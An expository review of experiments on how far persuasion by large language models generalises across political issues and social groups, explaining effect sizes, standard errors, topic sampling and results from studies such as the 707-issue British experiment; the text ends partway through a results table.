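# Persuasion by language models across issues and social groups: how far the effects generalise

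## What is measured when a language model persuades

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that write text in reply to text. Since 2022 social scientists have been testing whether this text can change people's minds about politics and society, and a large body of experiments indicates that it can. In their survey of this work, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. The experiments they collect cover vaccination, charitable giving, shopping and conspiracy theories as well as elections and public policy.

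Researchers test persuasion on one issue or a handful, and recruit participants from one country, usually through a company that pays people to fill in surveys. Readers tend to want to know whether a chatbot that shifts opinion on a carbon tax could also shift it on immigration, and whether Republicans would respond as Democrats do. Whether the results generalise that far depends on exactly what the experiments measure.

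### The standard experiment

In most of the studies, participants begin by giving their opinion on an issue, typically on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). A single answer is an unreliable measure of opinion, so researchers often ask several questions and average the answers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) used five questions per policy, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used three.

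A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a group that sees the persuasive material or one that does not. This makes the groups similar on average in age, party, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody recorded. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the material caused the difference.

The treatment group either reads a static message, which is a fixed text they don't reply to, or has a conversation with the model. The static messages used by Bai and colleagues averaged between about 190 and 290 words. In a conversation, the researchers instruct the model to argue for one side, and it answers whatever the participant types. Participants in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues had to complete at least two turns and could take up to ten; they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group does something unrelated. Bai and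 colleagues gave theirs a text on a subject such as the history of skiing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had theirs chat about impressions of autumn.

Everyone then answers the opinion questions again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average opinion after treatment minus the control group's. Comparing the treatment group only with its own earlier answers would also count the drift in people's answers that occurs even when nobody has argued with them. The control group's answers drift too, so the subtraction removes the drift.

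The choice of control group also determines which effect an experiment measures. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), all participants talk with a model that is trying to persuade them, and some are randomly assigned to read a warning first. Comparing them with the rest measures the effect of the warning.

Researchers used to worry about asking for opinions beforehand, because someone who has just answered 40 may answer 40 again to seem consistent, making the effect look too small. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies that compared designs with and without the earlier question. Both designs tended to give the same results, but the earlier question made the estimates much more precise. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most)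 Experimental Survey Research Applications*, a partial replication with 13,163 participants in three separate samples of US adults, supports using the earlier question in most survey experiments. Participants might also guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly. Bai and colleagues doubt that this alone explains their results, and cite earlier evidence that it seldom happens in online survey experiments.

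### Reading the numbers

In an invented experiment on raising the minimum wage, 400 participants talk with a chatbot that argues for the increase, and a control group of 400 talks with it about gardening. Average support for the increase starts at 50 in both groups, then rises to 56 in the first group and 51 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 56 − 51 = 5 percentage points. The control group's one-point rise is excluded because it occurred without any persuasion.

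A percentage point (pp) in this example is one unit on the 0–100 opinion scale. It can also mean one unit of a percentage share, so a rise in support from 40% to 45% of voters is 5 points. The two are not interchangeable, because average opinion can rise by 5 points without anyone moving from opposition to support if existing supporters become surer.

Scales differ between studies, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely opinions spread around their average. If the SD is 25 points, a 5-point effect is 5 / 25 = 0.2 SDs.

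A different sample of 800 people would probably have given an estimate other than 5 points. The standard error (SE) measures how much the estimate would typically vary between such samples. For two groups of 400 it is √(25²/400 + 25²/400), or about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 1.5 to 8.5 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, which makes chance a poor explanation of the result, but it is still wide, with an upper end more than five times its lower end.

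The earlier question makes the estimate more precise because people's second answers mostly follow their first. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, adjusting for the first answers multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. This reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points and narrows the interval to between 3.5 and 6.5. Without the earlier question, the researchers would need more than 4,000 participants to get an equally narrow interval. Neither interval accounts for how the effect might vary across issues, since the study covered only the minimum wage.

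Published effects are reported in all these units, and the choice of unit can make the same result look modest or enormous. Velez and colleagues measured opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved participants towards the chatbot's side by 0.36 SD (SE 0.027). That equals 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot, counting supporters as voting yes and everyone else, including neutral participants, as voting no. By this measure, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points (SE 2.06). A small move from neutral to mild support counts as a whole changed vote, so this shift cannot be treated as seven times as large as a 3-point shift on an opinion scale.

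### What "the effect generalises" can mean

If the invented minimum-wage result were real, the claim that it generalises could mean that people elsewhere also move towards the side the model argues, or that they also move by about 5 points. The first claim, about direction, is weaker and much easier to support. It may be enough for a psychologist who wants to know whether people respond to arguments at all, but a regulator who wants to know how many votes a chatbot could shift needs the size of the effect. People often take evidence of the same direction as evidence of the same size, and "elsewhere" is also ambiguous.

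Generalising may mean extending to other issues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose weakens its influence. This required issues on which chatbots do influence people, so the researchers chose 60 British policy stances for which Hackenburg and colleagues had already recorded high persuasion. Showing people the chatbot's purpose and its exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60, by an estimated 2 points or more. That is good evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion across these issues. But because the issues were chosen for high persuasion, the amount of persuasion in the experiment can't be used to estimate the amount on an ordinary issue.

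A model can also argue the opposite stance on the same issue. In the experiment on basic income, the open conversation moved prior supporters, who heard arguments against the payment, by 0.42 SD, and prior opponents, who heard arguments for it, by 0.22 SD. Both groups moved towards the side the model argued, but the first effect was nearly double the second. This comparison, which Velez and colleagues made after the fact, cannot isolate the effect of the stance, because supporters heard only one side and opponents only the other.

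An average effect is hard to generalise to other groups of people because it doesn't show how the effect varied among participants. An average of 5 points could mean that everybody moved by 5, that half the participants moved by 10 and the other half didn't move, or that half moved by 15 and the rest moved 5 points the other way. In the last case, even the direction of the average effect is wrong for half the participants.

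Researchers can also vary the outcome they measure. Noels and colleagues distinguish beliefs about what is true, attitudes for or against something, and intentions or actions. They describe an experiment in which even closely related beliefs responded differently. A conversation with a model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, but not their beliefs that it is nice or normal. Other studies measure actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tied each of eight issues to a real British petition to study what people did. The share of people who act and a shift on an opinion scale have no common unit, so their sizes can hardly be compared without a conversion. The timing of the measurement matters too, since opinion a month later is a different outcome from opinion a minute later, and Noels and colleagues find that few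 studies measure it again later.

Finally, the measured effect may depend on the setting. Velez and colleagues also had a chatbot slip its arguments on basic income into people's everyday conversations with it over eight weeks, whenever they fitted the subject. The estimated effect was still in the direction the chatbot argued, but at 0.034 SD it was about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation.

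### Six policies in late 2022

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, as ChatGPT was reaching the public. They preregistered all three, recording their questions and planned analyses beforehand. Participants read static messages written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models.

| Study | Policy | Model | Participants | Effect in points, 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval) |
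|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public smoking ban | GPT-3 | 1,203 | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) |
| 2 | Assault weapons ban | GPT-3.5 | 2,016 | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
| 3 | Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration | GPT-3.5 | 1,610 | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |

In the first two studies, other participants read messages by ordinary people competing for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive text. Those messages had effects of 3.36 and 2.35 points, and Bai and colleagues detected no difference between the effects of human and machine messages in either study.

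This is solid evidence, for its time, that the effect has the same direction across issues. All three intervals lie above zero, and the policies range from a smoking ban, on which the parties differ little, to gun control, on which they differ a great deal. The evidence on whether the size of the effect varies by issue is weaker. The estimate for smoking is twice the estimate for guns, but a rough calculation from the two published intervals puts the difference anywhere from just below zero to almost 4 points, so the true effects could be equal or far apart. If they do differ, the issue need not be the reason, because the second study also used a newer model, longer messages and a politically balanced sample. The third study allows a cleaner comparison between issues because the four policies were randomly assigned. With roughly 200 people per policy in each group, though, it could detect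 only large differences between policies.

Every message argued for its policy, and all six policies ask the government to do more. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about messages that argue against a policy, which limits what they can show about differences between groups. In an exploratory analysis of the first two studies, Bai and colleagues estimated that the effect was 5.16 points smaller among the strongest Republicans than among the strongest Democrats. That gap is larger than either study's average effect, so it is uncertain whether the messages raised or lowered support among strong Republicans. Democrats may have been easier to persuade, or both groups may respond better to arguments for what their own side tends to favour. Both explanations are equally possible, and only messages against a policy could have distinguished them. The first two studies also excluded anyone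 whose support for the policy was already above 95 out of 100, so their averages describe people who could still become at least somewhat more supportive.

The outcomes were all opinions, collected in a paid online survey with an attention check to screen out people who were not reading. Participants also came to rate the policies as smarter, more compassionate and more ethical, by about 3 to 5 points. They gave those ratings in the same sitting, and nobody measured what they did or thought later.

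Both the models and the format have changed since. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-3's messages on smoking with ones that GPT-4 wrote a year later, found the language very similar, and expected their results to hold for newer models. Newer models have also proved persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues, working with British participants and different issues, found that conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5, gains of 41% and 52%. Those percentages imply that the static messages moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly twice the figures from 2022. The country and the issues changed along with the model, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the model. The human comparison group has also changed, from lay writers to professionals, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

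## Why one issue says little about the others

The confidence interval from the invented minimum-wage experiment applies only to the minimum wage. Researchers usually want to test a broader claim, such as that chatbots can change political opinions, but use only one issue to test it. Methodologists call this a single-topic experiment; the eight-week study of universal basic income is an example. In *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, Clifford and Rainey (2025) worked out how often the interval from such an experiment would mislead a reader who took it as an estimate for issues in general.

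### The error from picking the issue

The argument starts from a list of all the issues on which researchers could have run the same experiment. The persuasive effect on issue j is δj, and the typical effect, δ, is the average of δj over the whole list. The effect on each issue differs from this average by ψj, so δj = δ + ψj. The standard deviation of these differences is the between-issue spread, σψ. If σψ were zero, the effect would be the same on every issue, and researchers could study any one of them.

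An experiment on issue j with N participants, half of them in each group, estimates δj. If opinions within each group have a standard deviation of σy, the usual standard error, calculated as in the minimum-wage example, is √(2σy²/N + 2σy²/N), or 2σy/√N. It depends only on how much opinions differ within each group and how many people took part, so it is the right measure of uncertainty about the effect on opinions of the minimum wage. But an experiment on a carbon tax would estimate a different δj, and the formula has no term for how δj varies between issues.

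The result therefore has two sources of error when used to estimate the typical effect: which people were assigned to which group, and which issue the researchers picked. If they picked the issue at random, the two errors are independent and their variances add, so the correct standard error is √(SE² + σψ²).

In a plausible example, Clifford and Rainey set σy to 1.87 and σψ to 0.18, both on a seven-point opinion scale. With 1,000 participants, the usual standard error is 2 × 1.87/√1,000, or 0.118. The correct one is √(0.118² + 0.18²), or 0.215, so the usual interval is only about 55% as wide as it should be. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, drawing a new issue each time, the usual 95% intervals would include the typical effect 72% of the time. Even these narrow intervals often include the typical effect because the estimates cluster around it.

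Adding participants makes the confidence interval less likely to contain the typical effect across issues. The usual standard error shrinks towards zero, so the interval narrows around δj, the effect on the issue studied, but the distance between δj and the typical effect does not change.

| Participants | Usual standard error | Correct standard error | Coverage, issue picked at random | Coverage, issue picked as easy to move |
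|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 92% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 72% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 51% | 25% |

A larger sample still improves the estimate, but far more slowly than the published interval suggests. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 participants cuts the usual standard error by more than 40% but the correct one by only about a tenth. Asking for people's opinions beforehand also improves the estimate less than the published interval suggests.

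Researchers testing a new idea often choose an issue on which they expect a large effect, such as one that people have heard little about. Clifford and Rainey cite an earlier study of party influence that used food irradiation because few people knew about it and the parties had taken no clear stands on it. In the last column of the table, they assume that the effect on the chosen issue is one between-issue spread above the typical effect, which makes it larger than the effect on 84% of issues. With 1,000 participants, 67% of the intervals then cover the typical effect, and nearly all the others lie too high. Using the correct standard error from the table would not fix these intervals, because it allows for an issue that might be unusual in either direction, whereas this estimate is too high on average.

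### The party-cue experiment

These values of σy and σψ come from an experiment that did not involve AI. It tested party cues, which are statements about where political parties stand. In one example from the talk *Topic Sampling* (Rainey, Clifford and Leeper, 2023), participants read that Democrats are more likely to favour legalising marijuana and Republicans more likely to oppose it, and then gave their own opinion. The effect is how far such a sentence moves people towards their own party's position.

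To choose policies, Rainey and colleagues searched an archive of American opinion polls from 2016 for questions with phrases such as "favor or oppose", removed duplicates and drew 48 at random. They ran the same experiment on each one. To check that they had assigned each party to the correct side, they compared Democrats and Republicans who had seen no cue. The two groups differed significantly in the expected direction on 77% of the policies and did not differ significantly on the rest.

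The researchers combined the results with a hierarchical model, which treats the 48 effects as draws from one bell-shaped distribution and estimates its centre and width together with the effect on each policy. When the result for one policy is noisy, the model uses the other results to move that policy's estimate towards the average. According to Chigney's summary in *Does your study's confidence interval cover the average of the effect sizes?*, the cues generally moved people towards their party, but by very different amounts. Effects tended to be larger on economic policies than on social ones, and smaller where people already knew the parties' positions, because they learned nothing new from the cue.

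A second experiment gave almost the same figures. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, studied 34 American policy issues and found σy = 1.8 and σψ = 0.18 once the scales are matched. Tappin also estimated that this spread is between one-third and two-thirds as large as the disagreement among published studies of party cues. A good part of the apparent conflict in the evidence could therefore arise because researchers picked different issues. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) had already argued that single-issue experiments on foreign policy hide systematic variation in how far political leaders sway the public, and that this variation depends on what people already thought about each issue.

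Chigney's main criticism is that the policies were sampled from questions pollsters happened to ask in 2016, and a list of everything they could have asked might have a different average effect. This is a fair point, since any typical effect depends on the list of issues used to calculate it. However, 40% of the sampled policies appeared again in 2019 polls, so the list was not specific to one election year. Chigney also doubts that one large experiment is better than a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many separate studies. In a single experiment, one team's habits in cleaning and classifying data affect all 48 estimates, while in a meta-analysis those habits would vary between studies. But each team in a meta-analysis may have picked an issue on which it expected persuasion to work, and averaging the results would preserve that bias.

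There is no strong reason to expect the spread of effects across issues (σψ) to be the same for AI persuasion as for party cues. A party cue tells people one fact, the party's position, which they already know for some policies but not others. A chatbot can look for an argument that the person hasn't heard, which might make its effects more similar across issues. But it might also have excellent evidence on some issues and very little on others, which would make its effects vary more. Even for party cues, the explanation is unsettled. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, describe mixed results from earlier tests of the theory that people use cues as a shortcut when they lack information or don't think hard. Estimating σψ for chatbots requires experiments with chatbots on many issues.

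### Predicting the effect on a new issue

The party-cue spread of 0.18 on a seven-point scale equals 3 points on a 0–100 scale, because a seven-point scale has six steps and 0.18/6 = 0.03. In the minimum-wage example, the estimate was 5 points with a standard error of about 1.8. If the same spread applies there, the standard error for the typical effect is √(1.8² + 3²), or about 3.5, and the interval runs from roughly −2 to 12. Measuring opinions beforehand as well would narrow that interval only to about −1 to 11.

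Using the minimum-wage result to predict the effect on immigration is even more uncertain. Immigration may differ from the average issue as much as the minimum wage does, and in the opposite direction, so the spread across issues counts twice in the uncertainty, √(SE² + 2σψ²). Even with the more precise design, the prediction ranges from about −3.5 to 13.5 points. Measuring the effect on the minimum-wage issue perfectly would hardly narrow this range.

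Results from many issues are a much better starting point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the typical effect is 9 percentage points and the standard deviation between issues is 3. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of issues have effects between about 3 and 15 points. A regulator who asks what a chatbot could do on an issue that nobody has studied should use this range. The interval for the typical effect might be much narrower, say 8.5 to 9.5, but it describes the average across issues and is easily mistaken for a forecast about a new one. Studying more participants or more issues would narrow that interval further but leave the range of 3 to 15 almost unchanged, because the range reflects real differences between issues. To narrow the range, researchers have to find out which features of an issue go with a large effect.

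The model used by Rainey and colleagues also assumes that effects follow a bell curve across topics. They tested it on four artificial populations of topics, each with an average effect of 0.36. In one, every topic had exactly that effect. In two others, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.25. In the fourth, each topic had one of only two possible effects, and the standard deviation was 0.72. The same average and standard deviation would result if four topics in five showed no effect and the fifth showed 1.8, or if half showed an effect of 1.08 and the other half an effect of 0.36 in the wrong direction. Because these two figures can't distinguish between such cases, Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, advise researchers to report the effects on particular topics as well as the standard deviation, and perhaps how those effects vary with features of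 the topics.

### The same problem with words and faces

Psychologists had this argument about the words, pictures and stories they show participants decades before political scientists had it. According to a Brunswik Society essay (2022), the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused colleagues of a "double standard" because they scrutinised how a study sampled people but generalised freely beyond its laboratory materials and conditions.

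The point became prominent in research on language, where Coleman raised it in 1964 and Herb Clark made it widely known in 1973, according to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose a researcher finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. An analysis that treats the words as fixed tests whether the result would hold for new people reading the same 40 words. But a claim about nouns and verbs in general must also hold for new words, so the analysis must treat the words as a sample and allow for the variation among them. That variation corresponds to σψ. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated two tests, one that allows only for variation among people and one that allows only for variation among words. In extreme cases, both could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

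Some researchers thought the warning was overstated. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, pointed out that careful design can control for differences between words. In a counterbalanced experiment, for example, every word appears in both conditions, so a difficult word slows people down equally in each. A control group gives persuasion experiments some of this protection. Subtracting its average removes the effect of how popular the minimum wage already is, but not the effect of how easily people change their minds about it, because that affects only the group that hears the arguments. The control group therefore supports a conclusion about the minimum wage but does not account for how much persuasion varies between issues.

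The danger is greater when researchers are comparing the materials themselves. Wells and Windschitl argued in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that an experiment with one example of each category has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. Their best example is research on children as trial witnesses. Some studies had found children less credible than adults and others had found them more credible, but most had used a single child and a single adult. When Wells and two colleagues had people rate the credibility of 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, the ratings varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

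A study of AI persuasion would make this mistake if it compared gun control with an obscure tax rule and concluded that familiar issues are harder to move. Any other difference between the two issues could explain the result. Such a comparison can even show the reverse of the true effect, which Wells and Windschitl call diametrical error. In one of their examples, adult witnesses are more credible than child witnesses on average, but the two distributions overlap by half. If a study used one randomly chosen witness of each age, the child would be more credible than the adult 10.7% of the time, or nearly 23% of the time with 71% overlap. Adding participants makes the error more likely, because it makes the misleading difference statistically significant.

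Trained researchers often overlook the problem of generalising from a single example. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of a fictional study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions, and more people helped the man. The study's stated conclusion was that gender made the difference. Only 8% of the faculty members who read about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice" noticed the problem, compared with 63% when the description used the names Frank and Judy. Readers of persuasion research can make a similar substitution by replacing "political attitudes" in a conclusion with the name of the issue.

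Survey experiments still typically use only one text for each condition, as did 97% of the 29 covered by *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*. Chatbot experiments largely avoid this dependence on a single text, because the model writes something different for every participant, but the results of a single-issue study still depend on that issue.

### What a single issue can establish

Clifford and Rainey still see a use for single-topic experiments. Early in a line of research, the aim is often to show that an effect exists, and a small study can do this if it uses an issue with a large effect. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. In the invented population, with a typical effect of 9 points and a spread of 3, an issue one spread above average has an effect of 12 points. Detecting it takes (9/12)², or about 56%, of the participants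 needed for an average issue.

Brauer and Kennedy (2023), in *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur*, give the best version of this defence, building on a 1983 article by the psychologist Douglas Mook. Some experiments test whether a thing can happen at all. Stanley Milgram's obedience studies put people in a situation that hardly anyone meets in daily life, and they were valuable because so many participants gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In 2022, whether text from a language model could change anyone's political opinion was a question of this kind, and the smoking-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues was enough to answer it.

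Generalising from one issue to "language models persuade people on political issues" requires a further assumption, that effects on different issues tend to have the same direction. Clifford and Rainey consider this reasonable for many research problems, but stress that it remains an assumption until someone studies other issues. Their error rates show the risk of relying on it when it is false. Suppose the typical effect is zero, with effects running one way on half the issues and the other way on the rest. An experiment with 1,000 participants on a random issue would then wrongly indicate a positive typical effect 14% of the time, against an intended 2.5%. With an issue picked as easy to move, the figure is 33%. If effects on all issues do share a direction, a convincing result on one issue establishes that direction for all of them.

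Whether effects on different issues share a direction depends on how large the typical effect is compared with the spread. If effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 9 points and a standard deviation of 3, only about one issue in 700 would show a reversed effect. With a mean of 3 points and the same standard deviation, 16% would. In that second case, an easy issue with an effect of 6 points, double the average, would need only a quarter as many participants as an average issue. Testing on an easy issue therefore saves the most money when effects are least likely to share a direction.

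The evidence on the assumption is mixed across fields. Party cues generally worked in the expected direction across the 48 policies, and the three experiments by Bai and colleagues all found movement towards the side that the messages argued. Persuasion may be a favourable case, since a reversal would mean that people on average moved away from the arguments they heard. Some findings in psychology have depended on the materials used. Brauer and Kennedy describe a finding that people judge food additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful. Other researchers reproduced it with the original ten names, but found no relationship with 50 new names they generated. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* describes how the literature on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bolder decisions than individuals, rested almost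 entirely on a single set of materials, which researchers later found to be highly unrepresentative.

An average over several examples can also hide effects in opposite directions. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, reanalysed an experiment in which participants chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, an expansive pose made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners: 23% in one pose and 22% in the other. Yet they chose one of the men 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an expansive one. Pose had a significant effect, in one direction or the other, for about half the photographs.

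Rainey and colleagues recommend sampling 25 to 50 topics. Simonsohn instead argues that five to ten well-chosen examples are often plenty, provided that researchers choose them to rule out rival explanations and examine each result separately. This is good advice for finding out why an effect occurs, but it is riskier for checking whether the effect has the same direction across political issues. If 16% of issues had reversed effects, a random sample of five issues would miss all of them 42% of the time, while a sample of 30 would do so less than 1% of the time.

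## How effects vary across policy issues

Several experiments have tested AI persuasion on many issues. The researchers mostly wanted to compare models or persuasion techniques, and used many issues so that their conclusions would not depend on a single one. Their results are still the most direct evidence on how much the effect differs between issues.

### Ten issues and static messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) tested static messages, as most researchers did at the time. Each of 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten American political issues, 720 in all, and 25,982 people took part. The most advanced models were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but with sharply diminishing returns, and most of their advantage disappeared once the analysis adjusted for whether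 the messages were coherent and on topic.

Ten issues are enough to stop one odd issue from deciding the result, and about 2,600 people per issue is a large sample. But ten issues are too few to measure precisely how much the effect varies between issues. Suppose researchers picked ten issues at random, measured each effect without error, and found a standard deviation of 3 points. If effects follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across all issues would still run from about 2.1 to 5.5 points. Nearly all issues would have effects within about 4 points of the average if the true value were at the lower end, or within about 11 points if it were at the upper end.

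### The 707-issue study

Hackenburg and colleagues tested far more issues and used conversations instead of static messages. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. The 19 models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the most advanced.

They began with ten policy positions from YouGov polls. These covered different policy areas, had moderate initial public support and were politically balanced, with four leaning towards Labour, four towards the Conservatives and two towards neither. One was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Another was that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public.

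For the later experiments, the researchers assembled a much longer list. They collected all 611 issue topics on YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current British politics, about individual people, or so specific to Britain that they would mean nothing in a country such as the United States, which left 384. They also chose 15 broad areas, such as healthcare, immigration and transport. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances on each sub-topic, adding 360. The researchers then read all 744 and removed the unclear, irrelevant or awkward ones, leaving 697.

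This is close to the topic sampling that Clifford and Rainey recommend, because a computer randomly assigned each participant a stance from a defined list. However, up to four of the 697 stances can concern the same sub-topic, such as voter ID. If effects on related stances are similar, the list provides less information about the variety of political issues than 697 unrelated stances would. The list also leans left, with 49% of the stances closer to Labour's position and 31% closer to the Conservatives'.

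Conversations on the 697 stances moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale, but the effect varied widely with the model and its instructions. The smallest model, which argued only about the original ten stances, moved opinion by 1.2 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8 points on the 697 stances. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

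Conversation was more persuasive than static messages on both lists of stances, by 2.94 points with GPT-4o on the list of ten and by 3.60 points with GPT-4.5 on the list of 697.

The main correlate of persuasion was information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model made in a conversation. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but this estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, and differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of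 its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the last experiment, models told to stress what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation, almost three times as many as models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Yet they were about 0.9 points less persuasive. The correlation also describes differences between instructions, not between issues, so it provides no evidence that people are easier to persuade on issues with more facts to cite.

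### The missing spread

GPT-4o moved opinion about as much on the ten stances as on the 697, so the ten were not unusually easy or hard to move as a group. Among participants who also answered a survey a month later, the initial effect was 8.80 points on the ten stances (SE 0.39) and 8.99 points on the 697 (SE 0.29). A month later, 3.17 and 3.75 points remained, respectively.

Averages can be similar even when effects differ widely between individual stances. If the spread between issues were 3 points, as in the party-cue experiment, the average of ten randomly chosen stances would typically differ from the overall average by 3/√10, or about 1 point. With 697 stances, the error would be about 0.1 points. The study therefore gives a precise estimate of the average effect across the stances on its list.

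Hackenburg and colleagues do not report the effect on each stance or how much effects vary between issues. The 170 tables in their supplement break the results down by model, training method, instructions and personalisation, but not by issue. The published results therefore don't show whether nearly all the stances have effects near 9 points or many are near zero and others near 20. They have released data and code for reproducing their results, and anyone who can match the responses to the stances could estimate the variation.

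If an effect were calculated for each of the 697 stances, the highest and lowest estimates would be an unreliable guide to the true range, because each would rest on few responses. Each stance has about 109 responses, of which only about 8 come from the control group, because the researchers assigned no more than about a tenth of participants to it. The published standard errors imply that, after adjustment for people's first answers, final opinions have a standard deviation of about 16 points among people who talked with a persuasive model and perhaps 8 in the control group. The standard error for a single stance is then roughly √(16²/101 + 8²/8), or 3.2 points, and most of it comes from the small control group.

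If every stance had exactly the same true effect of 9.4 points, the 697 estimates would still run from about −1 to about 20. A reader might conclude that AI persuasion backfires on some issues and is overwhelming on others, when all the variation is due to chance. When effects do differ, the noise adds to the real differences:

| True between-issue spread (points) | Spread of the raw estimates | Middle 95% of true effects | Middle 95% of raw estimates |
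|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | all 9.4 | 3.1 to 15.7 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.5 to 15.3 | 0.8 to 18.0 |
| 6 | 6.8 | −2.4 to 21.2 | −3.9 to 22.7 |

Raw estimates exaggerate the real differences more when those differences are smaller. A hierarchical model corrects for this by subtracting the variance that chance would produce. If the true spread were 3 points, the model would move each estimate a little more than halfway towards the average, so a stance with a raw estimate of 18 would end up at about 13.

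The same correction matters when researchers choose stances because they looked persuasive in earlier data, as in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. If the true spread were 3 points, the 60 stances with the highest raw estimates would appear to have an average effect of about 17 points. Their true average would be about 13, because stances reach the top of such a list partly through luck.

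The data are well suited to measuring the spread of effects across stances, although they are poor for identifying which stances are easy to move. With so many stances, the errors on individual ones largely average out. If the true spread were 3 points and the stances were unrelated, 697 noisy estimates could place it between about 2.6 and 3.3, compared with 2.1 to 5.5 for ten issues measured perfectly.

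The study's data could also show whether persuasion depends on the direction of the stance, by comparing arguments for opposite sides among people who started with the same opinion. This is possible because the models always argued for the stance as written, whatever the participant already thought, and many sub-topics include both liberal and conservative stances. The supplement does not include this comparison.

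### Two issues, argued from both sides

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) covered only two issues but had many more participants on each. The issues were whether to raise the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the reduced college fees that states charge their own residents. Its two experiments, with 19,145 participants, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

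In the first experiment, in August 2025, the models argued only one side of each issue. On immigration they argued for the reduced fees, and on the minimum wage they argued against the increase. Chen and colleagues measured opinion on a five-point scale. Converted to 0–100 units, the effects were 14.2 points on immigration and 13.0 on the minimum wage, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 2.6 points. The gap looks much larger when the measure is the share of people on the chatbot's side. By that measure, conversations shifted 20.3% of participants on immigration and 13.6% on the minimum wage.

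The count includes only people who change sides. Support for a higher minimum wage was already strong, so many people could shift their views without changing sides. The apparent difference between the two issues therefore depends largely on how the researchers measured opinion.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the second experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This time, each model argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the simple average of the four models' effects, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

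| Issue and side argued | Shift in share on chatbot's side (percentage points) | Shift on full scale (0–100 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration: for reduced fees | 25 (19 to 31) | 18 (14 to 24) |
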